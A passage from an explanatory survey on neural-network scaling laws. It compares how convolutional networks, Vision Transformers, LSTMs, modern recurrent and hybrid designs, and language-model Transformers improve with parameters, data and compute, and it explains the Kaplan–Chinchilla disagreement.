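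They also trained ConvNeXt in several sizes, with and without pre-training (training first on another, usually larger, data set before training on the target task). The pre-training set was ImageNet-22K, which has about 14 million images. All images were 224 pixels on a side.

| Network | N | ImageNet only | Pre-trained on 14 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 82.1% | 82.9% |
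| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 84.3% | 86.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 350 million | – | 87.0% |

From T to L, accuracy rises by 2.2 points without pre-training and by 3.7 points with it. The extra data raises the smallest network's accuracy by 0.8 points and the 198-million-parameter network's by 2.3, so the slope of accuracy against size depends on the amount of training data. Returns shrink in both columns, with the local exponent of the error rate falling from 0.11 to 0.04 without pre-training and from 0.19 to 0.05 with it.

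Higher image resolution can still improve accuracy more than extra parameters do in this family. Without extra training data, ConvNeXt-B reaches 85.1 percent on 384-pixel images, while ConvNeXt-L, with over twice the parameters, reaches 84.3 percent on 224-pixel images. ConvNeXt-B uses about 30 percent more arithmetic than ConvNeXt-L at the higher resolution.

Pre-training makes an even larger difference on CIFAR-100. Tan and Le's EfficientNet-B0, pre-trained on ImageNet, scores 88.1 percent with 4 million parameters, while the largest ScaleCNN, trained only on CIFAR-100, scores 75.3 percent with 4.7 million. The designs also differ, so pre-training may not account for all 13 points, but the ScaleCNN curve is clearly below the best accuracy available at its sizes.

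### Do Vision Transformers scale better?

By 2020, convolutional networks had dominated image recognition for most of a decade. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced a competitor, the Vision Transformer, in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. Convolutional networks have the useful built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, while a Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from data.

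The Vision Transformer's results depended heavily on the amount of pre-training data. After pre-training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the model with 307 million parameters did worse than the one with 86 million. With 14 million images the two were similar, and the larger one showed its full advantage only with JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared Vision Transformers with ResNets of similar computational cost on random subsets of JFT-300M. The ResNet-50 did much better with 9 million images, and the comparable Vision Transformer did better with 90 million or more.

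They then pre-trained seven ResNets, six Vision Transformers and five hybrids on the full collection. Averaged over five test sets, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much training compute as ResNets to reach the same performance. This was a better comparison than a table of published scores because one group trained all the networks on the same data. Its weakness was that the ResNets used a slightly modified version of a five-year-old design.

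Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* and repeated the comparison with NFNets, a newer family of convolutional networks. They trained networks of different depths and widths on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images, for between a quarter of a pass and eight passes through the data. The largest run took about 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. On logarithmic axes, the lowest loss on held-out images fell in a straight line as compute increased. This is a power law in compute, C, rather than parameter count, N, because the best network size and the best number of passes both grew with the compute budget, at about the same rate.

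After further training on ImageNet, the largest NFNet reached 90.3 percent accuracy, or 90.4 percent with an extra augmentation technique. The best reported NFNet trained without extra data had reached 86.8 percent. Smith and colleagues compared their result with published Vision Transformers and estimated those models' training time on the same chips.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Estimated pre-training, TPU-v4 core hours |
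|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3–90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 |

At similar budgets, the differences are too small to favour either NFNets or Vision Transformers. The comparison is approximate because the Vision Transformers had trained on a related collection of 3 billion images and the time estimates depend on the hardware. Smith and colleagues note that NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4 and run less well on other devices. Still, the result removes most of the support for a general two- to fourfold advantage for Vision Transformers, which seems to have come largely from comparing them with old ResNets.

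The network with the lowest pre-training loss did not always have the highest ImageNet accuracy either. For a fixed compute budget, slightly larger networks trained for slightly fewer passes were the most accurate after fine-tuning. A size chosen to minimise loss may therefore be a little too small for the best accuracy.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent Transformers and convolutional networks still have similar accuracy on ImageNet itself. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) updates the Vision Transformer with components from modern language models. With 87 million parameters, it scores 84.2 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for a ConvNeXt with 89 million. The large versions score 84.9 and 84.3 percent, but the Transformer has 304 million parameters to ConvNeXt's 198 million and uses almost twice the arithmetic. The ConvNeXt scores are the same as those published in 2022, four years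 before ViT-5.

Updating the components of a large Vision Transformer raised its accuracy by 1.15 points on 384-pixel images, about twice the gap between the large ViT-5 and the large ConvNeXt at that resolution. Design and training details can therefore matter more than the choice between convolution and attention. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compares EfficientNets with several Vision Transformers on microscope images and reaches the conclusion in its title.

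Convolutional networks and Transformers can respond differently to size, and the clearest recent evidence comes from medical scans. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) pre-trained both kinds of network to reconstruct hidden parts of three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans, drawn from a collection of 2.1 million. Enlarging the Transformer from 205 to 674 million parameters improved it substantially, but enlarging the convolutional network from 102 to 696 million helped only on the two tasks that involved detecting objects such as lesions.

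Two sizes per architecture and nine development data sets are too few to establish a scaling curve for either architecture. The training method may also partly explain the results, as Harsy and colleagues suspect that learning to reconstruct hidden parts suits convolutional networks poorly for tasks that depend on the whole scan. They kept the small convolutional network and the large Transformer as their final models. The convolutional network was more accurate at segmentation (outlining organs and tumours) across 34 data sets, although the Transformer had more than six times as many parameters. The Transformer was better at classifying whole scans.

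## How do recurrent networks scale, and how do they compare with Transformers?

Recurrent networks are the main alternative to Transformers in speech and text, though Transformers largely replaced them after 2017. Conventional LSTMs also improve steadily as they grow, but they gain less from extra training compute than Transformers do. Newer recurrent designs have closed much of that gap, and some reach a lower loss than a Transformer with the same compute. Most of these comparisons plot results against compute, C, instead of parameter count, N, which matters because two networks with equal N can need different amounts of arithmetic per token.

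### Early and late tokens

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, with the same 1,024-token context, and compared them by parameter count, excluding embeddings. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a context as well as Transformers of the same size, but had higher loss on later tokens. They plotted these results but reported no fitted exponent for the LSTMs.

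The amount of information each network carries forward could explain this pattern. An LSTM layer with 512 units passes 1,024 numbers from one token to the next (the memory c and the output h), however much text it has read. A Transformer layer of the same width keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, which is 10,240 numbers after ten tokens and about a million after a thousand, and it can look up any of them. Early in a text there is little to store, so the fixed size hardly limits the LSTM. Later, the same 1,024 numbers have to hold information about many more tokens.

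Tests on artificial tasks support this explanation. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to read a list of bits and report one of them. A Transformer was nearly perfect at every length. A modern recurrent network was right 83 percent of the time with 64 bits and 68 percent with 128, where guessing would give 50. On another task, the network had to follow a series of updates to some variables and give a final value. The recurrent network stayed nearly perfect as the series grew longer, while the Transformer's accuracy dropped quickly.

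*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that in a simplified version of Mamba, another modern recurrent design, recall accuracy depends on the state size multiplied by the number of layers. Accuracy is about 38 percent with a state size of 12 in one layer, 6 in two, 4 in three or 3 in four. A designer can add weights without enlarging the state, so parameter count is an incomplete guide to how much a recurrent network can recall.

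Kaplan and colleagues also tested a Transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly. It did slightly better than a standard Transformer with equal N, but it used more compute per parameter. A plot against N shows the benefit of reusing weights but not the extra compute.

### Loss against training compute

Droppo and Elibol compared LSTMs and Transformers by compute, using 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in homes. The networks predicted the next few slices of sound from the earlier ones. The loss was the absolute difference between predicted and actual sound features, so its values are not comparable with cross-entropy. For each architecture, they trained networks of several sizes, took the lowest loss any of them reached at each level of compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant floor to those losses. Both curves approach the same floor, 0.306, and Droppo and Elibol take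 this as a hint that the floor comes from the data rather than the architecture. The exponent α is 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers.

The compute needed to reach a given reducible loss r is proportional to r^(−1/α), so halving r takes 63.5 times as much compute for an LSTM and 33.7 times as much for a Transformer. With a shared floor, each halving therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute by 1.9. The LSTMs did better at the smaller sizes in the experiments, but Droppo and Elibol projected that Transformers would do better at larger ones if both trends continued. They fitted loss against parameter count only for Transformers, so they reported no LSTM exponent for N.

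Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues made a similar comparison for text in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026). Their Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, including embeddings. They fixed the loss floor at 1.9, close to the values from separate fits for each architecture, and fitted the lowest losses from 10¹⁶ operations upwards.

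| Study | Floor | Exponent of reducible loss against C, LSTM | Same exponent, Transformer | Compute to halve reducible loss, LSTM | Same, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droppo and Elibol, speech | 0.306 | 0.167 | 0.197 | × 63.5 | × 33.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, text | 1.9 | 0.067 | 0.093 | × 31,000 | × 1,700 |

The last two figures for text are calculated from the exponents. To reach a total loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much, so the reported ratio grew by a factor of 3.7. The exponents imply a factor of (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or 3.6, because the reducible loss falls from 3.4 to 2.5 between these two thresholds.

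These are weak language models by current standards. A loss of 4.4 is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1.2 percent. The figure of 29 also probably relies on some extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues used 40 training tokens per parameter, so their largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations by C ≈ 6ND, but the fitted LSTM line reaches a loss of 4.4 only near 10¹⁸.

A plot of the same runs against total parameter count would be hard to interpret, because much of the LSTMs' apparent growth would be growth of the embedding table. The widest LSTM has about 1.2 million weights in its single layer and 19.3 million in its embeddings. In the widest Transformer, more than half of the weights are in the layers.

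Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated their fits to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023 and around 100,000 times more than their own largest runs. They estimate that, at that scale, all the improvements they considered together make training 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM baseline. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better split of compute between N and D accounts for a factor of 3.7, and smaller changes account for the rest.

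The total is very sensitive to the gap of 0.026 between the exponents. If the gap changes by 25 percent in either direction, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The statistical uncertainty of each exponent is at most 0.001, but that covers only the scatter around the fitted lines, not the possibility that better training settings would have produced different lines.

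This possibility is a particular concern for the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) separately for each architecture, but they took most other LSTM settings from a 2017 study and found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. Individual settings can matter a great deal. For example, removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The LSTMs may also have had more difficulty learning longer patterns because training sent error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformers learned from whole sequences of 128 tokens.

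Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size and had a lower exponent. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the refinements made since 2017 explain little of the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Counting operations leaves out another handicap of the LSTM. Each step needs the output of the step before, so a processor can't work on all the tokens of a training text at once. Many newer recurrent designs avoid this by making the update linear in the state, which allows the processor to combine steps in any grouping. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write the update of Mamba-2, a widely used design of this kind, as

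S_t = γ_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with output S_t q_t.

The state S is a matrix of fixed size, and q, k and v are a query, key and value like those in attention. The network computes the factor γ from the current token, and γ controls how much of the old state is kept. Mamba is a state-space model, and closely related designs are called linear attention. The computation per token in these models stays constant as the text grows, whereas in ordinary attention it increases because each new token has more earlier tokens to look up.

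When the fixed-size matrix holds several items, they can interfere with one another. Suppose it contains two key-value pairs and nothing has faded. A query equal to the first key returns v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁). The second term is interference from the other pair, and it disappears only if the keys are at right angles. At most d keys made of d numbers can all be at right angles to one another, so beyond d items some interference is unavoidable. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes this interference as the main failure that newer variants try to fix. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, removes the content already stored under a key before it writes the new value. Merrill and colleagues used it as the recurrent design in their recall test.

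In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) kept the LSTM's nonlinear update and made it parallel in another way. Their method starts with estimated states at all positions, then corrects them together using Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated approximation. Three rounds of correction were enough. To reduce the computation needed for each correction, they changed the LSTM so that each unit's gates depend on that unit's own previous state rather than the whole layer's. They also added some components from Mamba.

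They trained this LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba-2 at four sizes. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. The parameter count N includes embeddings.

| Approximate N | Transformer | Adapted LSTM | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 8.62 |
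| Exponent of loss against N | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.093 |

The exponents are calculated from the smallest and largest networks, without a floor. They reflect growth in both parameters and data, because each network trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The adapted LSTM is less accurate than the Transformer at the smallest size and more accurate at the largest, the reverse of what Droppo and Elibol projected for speech. The changes to the LSTM's design may explain this, but Danieli and colleagues did not train a conventional LSTM at these sizes, so we can't tell from their results. The LSTM was still slower to train, taking 715 milliseconds per step at 7 billion parameters, compared with 520 for the Transformer.

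At 2.9 billion parameters, the LSTM had slightly lower perplexity than the Transformer but was less accurate on two sets of science questions. It scored 24 percent to the Transformer's 31 on ARC-Challenge, which uses school science questions, and 27 percent to the Transformer's 37 on OpenBookQA. Architectures can therefore rank differently by loss than by accuracy, even when N is nearly the same.

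### The xLSTM study

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM with a matrix state that can train in parallel. Three of the five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, are affiliated with NXAI, the company developing xLSTM. Beck and colleagues carried out 672 training runs, 380 with xLSTM and 292 with Transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2. The networks had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, including embeddings, and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

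With compute on the horizontal axis, xLSTM had the lower loss throughout the range, which covers more than four orders of magnitude. Beck and colleagues also fitted power laws to runs with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, from 22 to 550 for both architectures. The exponents of loss against compute were 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the Transformer. The xLSTM line is therefore lower but no steeper, and its advantage should not grow with compute in the way the Transformer's advantage over conventional LSTMs did. (These fits have no floor, so the exponents are not comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues.)

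Beck and colleagues then looked for the best network size at several fixed compute budgets. For each budget, they trained networks of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens, and took the lowest point of a parabola fitted to the losses as the compute-optimal size. For the same budget, the compute-optimal xLSTM was larger than the compute-optimal Transformer, although the two trained on similar numbers of tokens.

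This is possible because the usual estimate C ≈ 6ND leaves out the arithmetic of comparing each token with earlier ones. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a context of n tokens adds a fraction n/(12u) to the arithmetic of a Transformer of width u. At Beck and colleagues' standard context of 8,192 tokens and a width of 1,024, the increase is 67 percent. An xLSTM avoids most of this extra arithmetic, which leaves compute for more parameters. When Beck and colleagues increased the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the compute-optimal Transformer shrank considerably, while the compute-optimal xLSTM stayed about the same size.

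Compute-optimal xLSTMs and Transformers fell close to a single line when loss was plotted against parameter count N, so such an xLSTM and Transformer with equal parameter counts have nearly the same loss. The xLSTM's advantage at equal compute comes mostly from needing less arithmetic per parameter.

The xLSTMs were also faster on long inputs. With a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, an xLSTM produced its first token in 30 to 50 percent less time than a Transformer of the same size. After that, its time per token did not depend on prompt length, while the Transformer's increased with it. At this prompt length, the largest xLSTM generated each token faster than the smallest Transformer. With short prompts, there was little difference.

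These timings come from a single graphics processor handling one request at a time, whereas commercial services use many processors and serve many requests together. The Transformers also used the original form of attention, which stores more keys and values than some newer forms. Beck and colleagues measured only cross-entropy, so their results do not show whether xLSTM is also more accurate at recalling details from a long text.

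### Combining recurrence and attention

Many recent networks are hybrids, which contain both recurrent and attention layers. Merrill and colleagues compared a Transformer, a network made only of Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with one attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. They trained each design at seven nominal sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data per size, and fitted

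L(N, D) = E + A N^(−α) + B D^(−β).

The fitted exponent for parameter count was 0.252 for the Transformer, 0.226 for the hybrid and 0.183 for the purely recurrent network. The uncertainty was too large to tell them apart, even though every fit had an R² of at least 0.998. Merrill and colleagues therefore fixed the parameter and token exponents at 0.22 for all three designs and refitted the other constants. The only clear difference between the hybrid and the Transformer was then in B, the coefficient of the token term, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. If everything else were equal, the hybrid would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

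The advantage in tokens also appeared in a much larger run, where a hybrid with 7 billion parameters matched the loss of Olmo 3, an earlier Transformer of about the same size, with 35 percent fewer training tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49 percent fewer. At the end of the main training run, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics and on multiple-choice questions but behind in programming and general question answering. After a further stage of training, it was ahead in all four. However, Olmo 3 is not a pure full-attention Transformer, because three-quarters of its layers attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaced exactly those layers.

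Purely recurrent networks give less consistent results. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, Gated DeltaNet had the lowest estimated loss at small parameter counts. Their fits imply that it needs more tokens than a Transformer at 1 billion parameters but 1.7 times fewer at 70 billion, though 70 billion is far outside the measured range. In *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026), a related recurrent layer's advantage over attention shrank as the networks became wider. Its perplexity was 2.79 lower than attention's at width 128, 2.55 lower at 256 and 1.12 lower at 512, but 0.10 higher at 1,024.

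Results for Mamba-2 conflict. Danieli and colleagues found that it had a lower perplexity than the Transformer at all four sizes they tested, but Merrill and colleagues found it worse at most sizes, especially the larger ones. In the study by Merrill and colleagues, Mamba-2's average loss at 1 billion parameters on a set of mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks was 0.72 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.68 for the Transformer. They trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times as many as Danieli and colleagues, and used different data and a slightly different version of Mamba-2. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

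Qiao and colleagues found that architecture had almost no effect on ordinary loss. They compared a Transformer with six hybrids in which half the layers used full attention. Three of the hybrids used recurrent layers for the other half, and three used attention limited to a short window. The main experiments covered 15 to 104 million parameters, excluding embeddings. When they extended the fitted curves to 480 million, the losses of all seven designs were nearly the same. On a measure of prediction that depends on distant text, the hybrids differed considerably early in training but came close to the Transformer with enough data.

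They also tested which layers in the hybrids retrieve distant information. Limiting the full-attention layers of a trained hybrid to about 2,048 tokens sharply worsened its predictions on long documents, but limiting the recurrent layers in the same way made little difference. Even recurrent layers that could in principle carry information across the whole document retained little of it over long distances. The hybrids relied on attention to retrieve distant information, the task on which Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs had fallen behind.

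## How does Transformer performance depend on parameter count?

In Transformer language models, loss falls smoothly as parameter count rises. How much it falls depends on how much text the network trains on, and the fitted exponent depends on which weights are counted as parameters. The two best-known formulas, from 2020 and 2022, imply different ideal network sizes. Later experiments showed that much of this conflict came from how the 2020 study counted parameters.

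### The 2020 power law

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Their text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and amounted to about 22 billion tokens. A standard run processed 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the collection. In full, their power law for networks with ample data and training time is

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

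This gives a loss of 4.02 at a million parameters and 2.38 at a billion, equivalent to probabilities of 1.8 and 9.3 percent for the correct token. On books, Wikipedia and other kinds of text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell with nearly the same exponent.

At a fixed N, the shape of the network had little effect on loss. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Because the exponent is so small, though, reducing the loss by 3 percent through size alone would take almost 50 percent more parameters.

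The formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, since text is partly unpredictable, but saw no sign of it in their range. They did see the curve flatten when data was short. To describe this, they trained networks of several sizes on subsets of the text and fitted a joint formula:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103.

As N grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the loss approaches a value that depends only on D, about 2.0 for 22 billion tokens. Each eightfold increase in N requires roughly five times as much text to avoid a penalty from limited data.

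### What doubling N buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 Transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They counted embeddings in N and fitted a sum of three terms:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is the floor, the second is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

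At 1 billion parameters, the second term is 406.4 / 1,148, or 0.354. Doubling N multiplies it by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, so the loss falls by 0.074. At 70 billion parameters, the term is 0.083, and doubling N lowers the loss by 0.018. The second doubling adds 70 times as many parameters but lowers the loss by only about a quarter as much, so each added parameter has about 1/300 of the effect.

| N | Fall in loss if N doubles | Loss with 300 billion tokens | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens |
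|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.074 | 2.295 | 2.207 |
| 10 billion | 0.034 | 2.103 | 2.015 |
| 70 billion | 0.018 | 2.025 | 1.937 |
| 280 billion | 0.011 | 1.993 | 1.905 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.941 | 1.853 |

These values come from the formula with its published, rounded constants, and some of the sizes are well beyond those of the networks used in the fit. The losses in each column cannot fall below the floor plus that column's data term. By this formula, adding parameters to a 70-billion-parameter network trained on 300 billion tokens could lower its loss by at most 0.083, and raising its training text to 1.4 trillion tokens instead would lower it by about as much. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-fitted a partial reconstruction of the data and found a higher floor and a smaller data term, but its constants give almost the same benefits from doubling N, at 0.077 and 0.017.

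The exponents of 0.34 and 0.076 differ so much partly because 0.34 applies only to the part of the loss that depends on N, while 0.076 applies to the whole loss. With unlimited data, the total loss in the three-term formula falls as N^(−0.076) when N is around 400 million. It falls faster in smaller networks and more slowly in larger ones.

The two studies also differ on how size and data interact. In the three-term formula, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.074 whatever the value of D. In the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the same step lowers it by 0.119 with unlimited text, 0.094 with 22 billion tokens and 0.034 with 2.2 billion. It seems plausible that a network trained on little text would gain less from extra parameters, and recent work gives this idea some support. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches in a formula that links the effects of N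 and D. On one large set of runs, extending the fit to new values of N gave an error of 0.47 on the paper's scale, against 1.48 for the three-term formula. But in the test labelled "far", the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

### The best size for a fixed amount of compute

With a fixed compute budget, a larger network has to train on fewer tokens, because C ≈ 6ND. Increasing N by 1 percent then shrinks the parameter term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent, where α and β are the exponents 0.34 and 0.28. The best size is the one at which these two changes cancel:

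α × 406.4 / N^α = β × 410.7 / D^β.

Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The exponent is 0.45 with the rounded constants and 0.46 with the unrounded ones.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked this with two methods that did not rely on the formula. The first took the training run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, and the best N grew as C^0.50. The second used nine compute budgets and the parabola method that Beck and colleagues later applied to xLSTM, and gave C^0.49. Kaplan and colleagues had reported C^0.73. For ten times as much compute, their exponent implies a network 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as many tokens, whereas an exponent of 0.5 implies that both should grow 3.2-fold.

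Hoffmann and colleagues tested the newer rule by training Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters. It used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier network four times its size. The table compares both with two other large networks of the period on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage.

| Network | N | Training tokens | MMLU accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy |
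|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% | 76.2% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | – | 76.6% |

The smallest of the four networks has the highest accuracy on both tests, so a line fitted through these points would slope downwards on MMLU. As with the mixed image classifiers, the networks differ in more than size. Chinchilla was also trained with a different optimiser from Gopher and a slightly different mixture of text. Its larger training set may also have contained more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the language-modelling scores than on tests such as MMLU. They ran a smaller comparison with fewer differences, training two networks with 10²¹ operations each. The one with 2.80 billion parameters, close to their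 recommended size, finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion, close to the size the 2020 rule recommends.

For a given amount of compute, loss is only slightly higher when a network is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size. With Chinchilla's compute, the three-term formula gives a loss of 1.934 at 17.5 billion parameters, 1.930 at 35 billion, 1.937 at 70 billion and 1.983 at 280 billion. Loss therefore varies by less than 0.01 over the fourfold range from 17.5 to 70 billion. At fixed compute, loss first falls and then rises with N, even though more parameters always reduce it when D is fixed.

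The usual summary of these results is a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller network on far more tokens because it takes less compute to run. Its loss can then be much lower than that of an older network of the same size. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) describes networks of 1.2 to 2.4 billion parameters that, with better training on more data per parameter, rival others of 7 to 13 billion.

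A developer who has run out of new text can still reduce the data term by repeating the existing text. According to the same survey, this works well for up to about four passes, but the benefit disappears after around 16.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning-rate schedule had contributed to the 2020 study's higher exponent. Training usually raises the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lowers it gradually. The 2020 study used the same long schedule for nearly every run, so a network stopped early had not yet benefited from the lower rates. This made short runs look worse than they needed to. In later experiments, other choices mattered more.

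In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song concentrate on the embedding weights. For the networks in the 2022 study, they approximate the total count as

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N excludes embeddings. A network with 1 million other parameters then has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million has 20.2 million. The count without embeddings rises tenfold, while the total rises only 3.5-fold. If the best total size grows as C^0.5, the best size without embeddings must grow faster while the embeddings still make up a large share of the network. At a billion parameters they add less than 5 percent, and the two counts grow almost together.

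To see how much this could explain, Pearce and Song used the three-term formula to simulate training curves for 20 network sizes covering the range of the 2020 study. They excluded embeddings from both N and C and fitted a power law for the best size as a function of C. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the re-fitted ones, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020. The simulated relation was curved, so these exponents are averages over a limited range.

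They then trained five small networks, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, while leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. Both calculations used the same networks, text and losses, so the difference of 0.25 came entirely from the definitions of N and C. These five networks are too few and too small to establish how large ones behave.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) started with a set-up like that of the 2020 study and changed it in steps. They did over 900 training runs with networks of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

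| Set-up | Exponent of best N against C, RefinedWeb | Same, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Like the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Output layer included in N and C | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Decay removed, other training settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The output layer turns the network's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues shared this layer's weights with the embedding table, which may be why they left out its arithmetic along with the embeddings. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the output layer uses all its weights in multiplications for each token. Among the networks Porian and colleagues tested, omitting the layer understated the size of the largest by about 10 percent and the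 smallest by about 90 percent. Porian and colleagues count the output layer in N but not the input embeddings, so the three studies in the dispute define N differently.

In the 2020 set-up, warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of network size. Small networks with small compute budgets could spend most of their training in warm-up and needed extra tokens to get past it. This inflated the best token count, D, at low compute, so D then grew slowly with compute and the best parameter count, N, appeared to grow too fast. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the network's parameter count.

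Their last change mattered because large batches left small networks with only a few hundred training steps. With smaller batches and retuned settings, the exponent reached about 0.5 without learning-rate decay. Decay lowered the loss but had little effect on the best network size. The best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the first RefinedWeb set-up and from 14 to 16 in the last.

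The exponent of 0.73 already included a correction for batch size. The uncorrected exponent was 0.88, which is the value to compare with the first row of the table. Porian and colleagues repeated the corrected analysis and obtained 0.717. Both explanations put parameter counting first, but they differ on how much of the gap it explains. In the step-by-step experiment, counting the output layer closed a little over a third of the gap, and that share might change if the steps were taken in a different order.

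How researchers count parameters also affects how fast loss appears to fall with compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.057 for the whole loss, while the three-term formula implies 0.155 for the part above the floor. Pearce and Song got 0.066 from simulated data when they excluded embeddings, used small networks and omitted the floor. They recommend counting all parameters and including a floor.

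Assuming the newer rule is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the older rule uses compute almost as efficiently within the range tested in 2020. The gap widens at larger scales but remains below a factor of ten for much of the compute range in current use.

### Transformers for images

For Vision Transformers, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, varied network size from 5 million to 2 billion parameters and training data from 1 million to 3 billion images. They measured the error rate on ImageNet after further training, either on the full set or on ten images per class. Rather than fit error against N, they took the best results at each level of compute and described them with

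error = a(C + d)^(−b) + c.

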